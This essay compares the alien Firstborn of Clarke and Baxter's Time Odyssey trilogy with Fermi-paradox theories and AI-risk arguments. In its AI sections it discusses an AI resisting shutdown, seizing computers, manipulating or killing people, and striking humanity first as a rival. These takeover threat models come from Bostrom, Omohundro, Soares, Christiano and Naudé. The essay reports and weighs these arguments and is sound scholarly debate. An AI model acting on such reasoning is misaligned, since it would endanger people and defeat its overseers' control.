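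Liu's hunters attack because they fear civilizations that may be their equals. The Firstborn don't really fit that description, because they are dominant and attack to ration a limited supply of energy. They have no need to hide and seem to put the risk of revealing themselves at zero, since they leave Eyes hanging in plain view and take two thousand years over an attack. Because they are protecting energy rather than their own survival, the energy their weapon uses matters, and we must again compare the energy in a moving planet with the energy humanity would have used.

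The plot suggests that killing newcomers to save energy is a mistake, since the last survivors on two other planets help humanity and the Lastborn are at war with the Firstborn. A species that kills for this reason makes enemies of any survivors, and it then has a second reason to kill them, which is to stop them from attacking.

### Could a suppressor be the Great Filter?

Such a species would also have to be very thorough to be Hanson's Great Filter. In 2018 Berezin proposed a similar idea, "first in, last out", in which the first life to travel between the stars destroys all its competitors as it expands. It probably does this without intending to or even noticing, just as builders can flatten an anthill without any malice toward ants. Only one species has to behave this way, and a rogue AI would also be enough.

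An older race of the kind Berezin describes could not have overlooked us, because its expansion would have used up our planet long ago. Since we are here, he concludes that we are probably the first and that we will destroy the others. He calls this future worse than extinction and hopes he is wrong. The Firstborn are easier to reconcile with an inhabited Earth because they kill without settling, which would also leave the sky empty.

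A careless expander might not destroy everyone. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer (2024), in *Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model*, simulated a flat galaxy of 200 habitable planets. Each inhabited planet sent colonists to its nearest neighbour once its population and technology were high enough, and a simple battle equation determined who kept a disputed planet. Even the dominant civilizations left large gaps where small ones survived, because some colonies ran out of attempts and others had only unsuitable planets nearby. The model is crude, but it casts doubt on Berezin's claim that the first expander "necessarily" removes all its competitors. A deliberate suppressor with an Eye on every world would not leave such gaps.

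A suppressor would still need to be almost perfect to explain the silence. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that any proposed cause must be "extremely reliable". For example, the paradox would remain even if 99 per cent of civilizations annihilated themselves. Likewise, if 10,000 civilizations had arisen in the Milky Way, a suppressor that caught 99 per cent of them would leave a hundred, and one would be enough to end the silence. For an even chance that none escaped, the suppressor could miss only about one in 14,000.

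The Firstborn of the novels do much worse than that, because humanity survives both of their attacks. But they can try again. If each attack had an even chance of success, only one target in 16,000 would survive fourteen attacks. At the novels' interval of thirty years, fourteen attacks would take about four centuries, well within the 1,500 years humanity would need to match the Sun. This assumes that the chance of success stays the same, but in the trilogy people learn from each attack.

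As Hanson's arithmetic suggested, there may be no need for a suppressor. Estimates of the number of civilizations usually multiply several factors, such as the share of planets on which life begins, using one best guess for each. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord use an invented case to show how this misleads. In it, nine factors each have an unknown value between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all of them gives a hundred civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, so an empty galaxy looks practically impossible. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time, because a few low values are enough to make life extremely rare.

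Using ranges that reflect what scientists know, they found a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before accounting for the silence. Accounting for it raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 per cent, depending on which observations one counts, mainly by lowering the estimate of how often life begins. The estimate of how long civilizations last barely changes.

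## Comparison with a superintelligent AI that competes for resources

The comparison with AI depends on whether a machine built on Earth could come to reason as the Firstborn do, even if no such species exists. Philosophers and computer scientists were working out much of this reasoning while Clarke and Baxter were writing the trilogy.

### Energy, the singleton and the AI drives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with almost the same picture as the Firstborn's chapter of *Time's Eye*. The universe holds a large stock of negentropy, and stars are turning it into waste heat unused. Bostrom measured the loss in human lives. The Virgo Supercluster has about 10¹³ stars. If each could power 10⁴² computing operations a second, and a brain needs 10¹⁷, the supercluster could hold 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. Every century of delay in settling it therefore loses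 about 10³⁸ potential lives, or 10²⁹ a second. The loss is still more than 10¹³ lives a second if we count only biological people and assume ten billion per star.

Bostrom and the Firstborn agree that the supply of usable energy is finite, but Bostrom considers a star's light wasted when it shines on empty planets, while the Firstborn consider it wasted only when somebody uses it. An AI that reasoned like Bostrom would build as much as it could.

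Bostrom argues for keeping humanity safe until it can spread. Galaxies last for billions of years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. But even on the smaller estimate, a delay of one thousandth of a second means more lives lost than there are people on Earth. An agent that could spread without us, only added up totals, and treated people as replaceable would accept our extinction to avoid that delay. Bostrom does not draw this conclusion, but by this reasoning the Firstborn could believe they were being benevolent.

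Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. One way to become a singleton is to gain a decisive lead in AI and use it to stop everyone else from catching up. This is the closest parallel in the AI literature to the Firstborn's policy, although it doesn't require killing anyone. Bostrom expected such an agency to hold others back "especially in technological areas essential for its security", so it might forbid a few technologies and otherwise leave people alone. He also thought a singleton could prevent a race to colonize space that would use up shared resources. The Firstborn have the same worry, but they respond by killing their competitors.

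The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why a machine would seek resources in a March 2008 talk, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It will resist being switched off, because it could then win no games. It will also try to get more computing power to improve its play, if necessary by breaking into other machines. It needs no hatred or ambition to do this. Omohundro lists "space, time, free energy and matter" as the resources that help with almost any goal, and free energy is close to what the third novel calls exergy.

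Omohundro (2013) added in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a machine that acquires resources early can use them for longer and gains a first-mover advantage in keeping others from using them. If others already have the resources, the machine can get them by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, and he thought a machine would follow them unless its goals counteracted them. He therefore recommended building machines with cooperative goals and backing those goals with laws and enforcement.

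Bostrom later named the general pattern instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as survival, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent uses. An AI told to make 32 paperclips could go on using resources forever to check that there were 32. Space makes the problem worse, because launching one self-copying probe could be enough to bring in the resources of a galaxy.

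Bostrom's claim was strongest for a singleton. Like the hunters of the dark forest, an AI that suspects other superintelligences exist has to consider how they would react, and Bostrom thought nobody fully understood how this would change its incentives.

### Side effect, material or rival

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated the argument bluntly in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare's review). In an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares explained why an AI indifferent to humanity would still destroy it. The post and the discussion below it describe three ways this could happen.

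An AI could cause human extinction as a side effect of gathering resources. If it enclosed the Sun to collect its light, for example, the Earth would freeze. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to the post, thought it more plausible that very fast industrial growth would wreck the climate first.

An AI could also use us as material. Soares repeats Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else", and adds that plants and animals contain energy. He recalled, without checking, that burning the living things on a square metre of the Earth's surface yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. Even if that held for the whole Earth, the Sun gives off as much energy in less than half a millisecond. Soares argues that the AI could use the Sun and would burn the forests as well, as long as this yielded more energy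 than it took.

Finally, an AI might remove us as rivals. People who have built one superintelligence can build another, which could endanger the first even if people alone could not. Soares thought it would be easier for the AI to take us apart than to watch us closely enough to prevent this. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023) raises the related danger that several superintelligences could fight one another and leave the Earth uninhabitable, killing us as a side effect.

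A Time Odyssey depicts the Firstborn removing a rival. They take nothing from the Earth, and they deliberately send another planet into the Sun. Like Soares's AI, they act on a forecast, but they object to what we would consume, whereas Soares's AI acts against a machine that could challenge it. Their motive is closer to Omohundro's first-mover advantage, which concerns keeping resources from others.

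The Firstborn are a poor picture of indifference, though. An AI that killed humans as a side effect would not study them first, whereas the Firstborn watch the Earth for eons and make a copy of it to inspect before they try to wipe humanity out.

### What killing us would gain

Christiano complained that Soares had not put numbers on any of this. He guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth habitable might slow it down by about a month. With so little at stake, even a faint preference for or against our survival would decide whether the AI spared us, and Christiano thought a faint preference quite likely. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wildlife and other causes that bring them no profit.

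The Firstborn could have been generous using just as few resources. By Bostrom's count of stars, leaving humanity the Sun would have meant giving up one ten-trillionth of the supercluster. They would also have had to stop humans from leaving, but another commenter on Soares's post pointed out that several superintelligent police officers for each human would use little energy compared with the human's own body. This also weakens Soares's claim that killing is easier than watching, because even if it is, the difference could be too small to matter to a superintelligence.

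Soares conceded that he was not highly confident that humanity would get nothing. We might, for example, end up with a small future on an asteroid turned into a computer. But he warned that an AI that cared slightly about something like humans might replace us with a version it liked better. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 per cent, and thought conflict was the most likely cause. An AI at war with another AI might be unable to risk a month's delay, and a weak one might see no way to control people except by killing them. Soares expected such wars to be short, because one AI would soon gain a decisive advantage. On Christiano's account, a power with no serious competitors has the least reason to kill, and the Firstborn have been in that position for most of their history.

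Even two sides that want the same resources usually do better by dividing them than by fighting. Suppose an AI and humanity both want a stock worth 100, the AI would win a war nine times in ten, and each side would lose 5 in the fighting, whoever won. Fighting is then worth 85 to the AI and 5 to humanity on average, so both would prefer a division of 88 to 12. As the AI's chance of winning approaches certainty, it can demand nearly everything, but it still avoids the losses of war by agreeing to a division.

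A less powerful AI has more reason to hold back. Suppose a successful attack would bring it 100, a failed attack nothing, and cooperation 60. It should then attack only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent, even ignoring any losses from fighting. If its goals took so few resources to satisfy that cooperation would bring it 99, that chance would have to be above 99 per cent. One way to make such systems safer would therefore be to give them goals that people can satisfy with few resources.

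Bargains break down when one side cannot trust the other to keep them, and growth makes trust harder. A humanity that settled for 12 today might be strong enough in a thousand years to demand half. This could explain why the Firstborn do not negotiate, although a species that can throw planets between stars could presumably enforce a treaty. With an AI, the roles are reversed because the AI is the side that is growing. People have a reason to shut it down before it becomes too strong, and it has a reason to act first.

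Soares did discuss trade, noting that horses became much rarer after the invention of the car and that an AI would stop trading with us once it could turn our atoms into a better trading partner. Similarly, *Resources for Chapter 5* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website argues that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. These are good reasons not to expect an AI to keep paying for our work. But they do not answer the bargaining argument, which depends on our being able to do damage in a war, as horses could not when cars replaced them.

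### If the aliens are machines

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Wim Naudé (2023) argues that advanced aliens are probably AIs. He assumes that our own path is typical, and that simple AI leads to AI that improves itself, then to superintelligence, then within about forty years to a singleton, and eventually to a machine that spreads through the galaxy. Civilizations with a head start of millions of years would have finished this process long ago. By this reasoning the Firstborn would be machines, though the novels leave that open. But every step is a forecast, and Naudé also takes it as nearly certain that other civilizations exist, although Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found that we may well be alone.

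Naudé gives two reasons why such an AI would threaten us. One is the dark forest, which he illustrates with two simple games. In the first, Earth decides whether to broadcast, and an alien civilization that hears the signal can reply, stay silent or strike. If the aliens strike, Earth loses 1 and they gain a little, because they have averted a possible future attack. Otherwise both sides score zero. The aliens therefore strike if they hear a signal, so Earth does better to stay quiet. In the second game, aliens who hold back give Earth the chance to strike them, so they strike first.

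The scores predetermine the outcome of both games. Friendly contact is worth nothing, weapons take no resources and never miss, and no third party is watching. The aliens' only gain is averting an attack, so a species as powerful as the Firstborn would gain nothing.

Naudé's other reason is competition for territory. Every planet's resources are finite, natural selection may favour civilizations that expand, and a civilization that leaves its neighbourhood empty risks losing it to another. An alien AI would then have an incentive to take the Earth before humanity spreads. This is closer to the Firstborn's motive, but it leads to occupation, whereas the Firstborn destroy civilizations without occupying their planets.

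Naudé admits that both arguments may rely too much on human habits of thought. AIs with a different evolutionary past might not see each other as threats, and might cooperate or stay apart. They might also explore by remote sensing and make whatever they need at home.

Naudé's advice is less cautious. He wants humanity to develop AI faster and keep its economy growing so that it can defend itself, but also to avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization. These aims conflict, and pursuing faster AI and growth would be disastrous against the Firstborn, because they punish growth. There also seems to be no hurry. Naudé cites an estimate that we will meet expanding aliens in about 500 million years, and on Bostrom's figures it would be worth waiting ten million years to make AI even one percentage point less likely to destroy us.

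Naudé also suggests that AI could be the Great Filter, a technology that every civilization discovers and none survives. He writes the number of civilizations that colonize galaxies as N × p × q, where N is the number of planets on which life could start, p the chance that one of them produces intelligent life like ours, and q the chance that this life goes on to colonize. But an AI that killed its makers and then spread would be as visible as its makers would have been, so astronomers would not notice any reduction in q. Instrumental convergence implies that such an AI would have strong reasons to spread. AI can therefore explain why the sky looks empty only if it usually perishes with its makers, stays at home or hides. It is a weaker explanation the more closely it resembles Omohundro's acquisitive robot.

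Any civilization already in the galaxy has a reason to stop us from building a dangerous AI that would spread. If old civilizations are quietly watching the Earth, they would be unlikely to let us release a machine that could consume the galaxy, and they might prevent it peacefully or by destroying us. This reverses the roles in the comparison, because the Firstborn then stand for frightened neighbours and the superintelligence is the newcomer they want to prevent.

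The Firstborn can be read as attacking humanity before it builds a superintelligence, but the trilogy doesn't require this reading. A superintelligence with Omohundro's drives would be the largest user of exergy that humanity could produce, and an attacker who waited for it to appear might be too late. But in the books the Firstborn object to energy use and war in general, and nothing suggests that they had computers in mind. If computers had been their concern, they could have stopped at an eruption like the first, which disabled electronics and left civilization standing.

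An AI on Earth would also have a reason to spare humans if it thought that aliens might be watching and might judge it by how it had treated its makers. A radio warning from Earth might make the AI think this more likely, although any aliens close enough to matter probably know about us already.

### Stories as thought experiments

Baxter has defended this way of using fiction. In *Imaging the Alien* (2009), he reviewed science fiction for specialists in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He wrote that the more thoughtful works could serve as "a bank of thought experiments" for planning strategies and policies, though he grants that science fiction is mainly there to entertain.

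The artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, is much more suspicious of stories about AI. He accepts that they can supply metaphors for thought experiments, but not that they can supply forecasts, because their authors write drama for a popular audience. He also argues that fiction can fix an idea in engineers' minds whether or not it is valid, and he names Clarke among the writers who have inspired several generations of engineers.

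Baxter and Grba disagree less than they seem to. A thought experiment can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether the premises are true. Checking whether a finite supply of energy is a reason to kill newcomers takes only arithmetic and some game theory. But Clarke and Baxter gave humanity a warning, a working shield and friendly AIs for the sake of the story, so nobody should expect the same from a real superintelligence.

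Yudkowsky and Soares also use a story. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes the parable in the second part of their book, in which an AI releases a seemingly mild virus. The virus causes hundreds of rare cancers, and people have to turn to the AI for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they are not predicting this particular scenario.

Grba also criticizes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought these ideas to a wide audience. He sees no reason why a program built to pursue a fixed goal would come to define domination and make it its ultimate purpose. Instrumental convergence does not require domination to be the ultimate purpose. The only goal of Omohundro's robot is to win at chess, and it takes other people's computers because they help it win. Grba also objects that Bostrom treats superintelligence as obviously possible without explaining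 how it would arise, which is an engineering question that cannot be answered by reasoning about motives.
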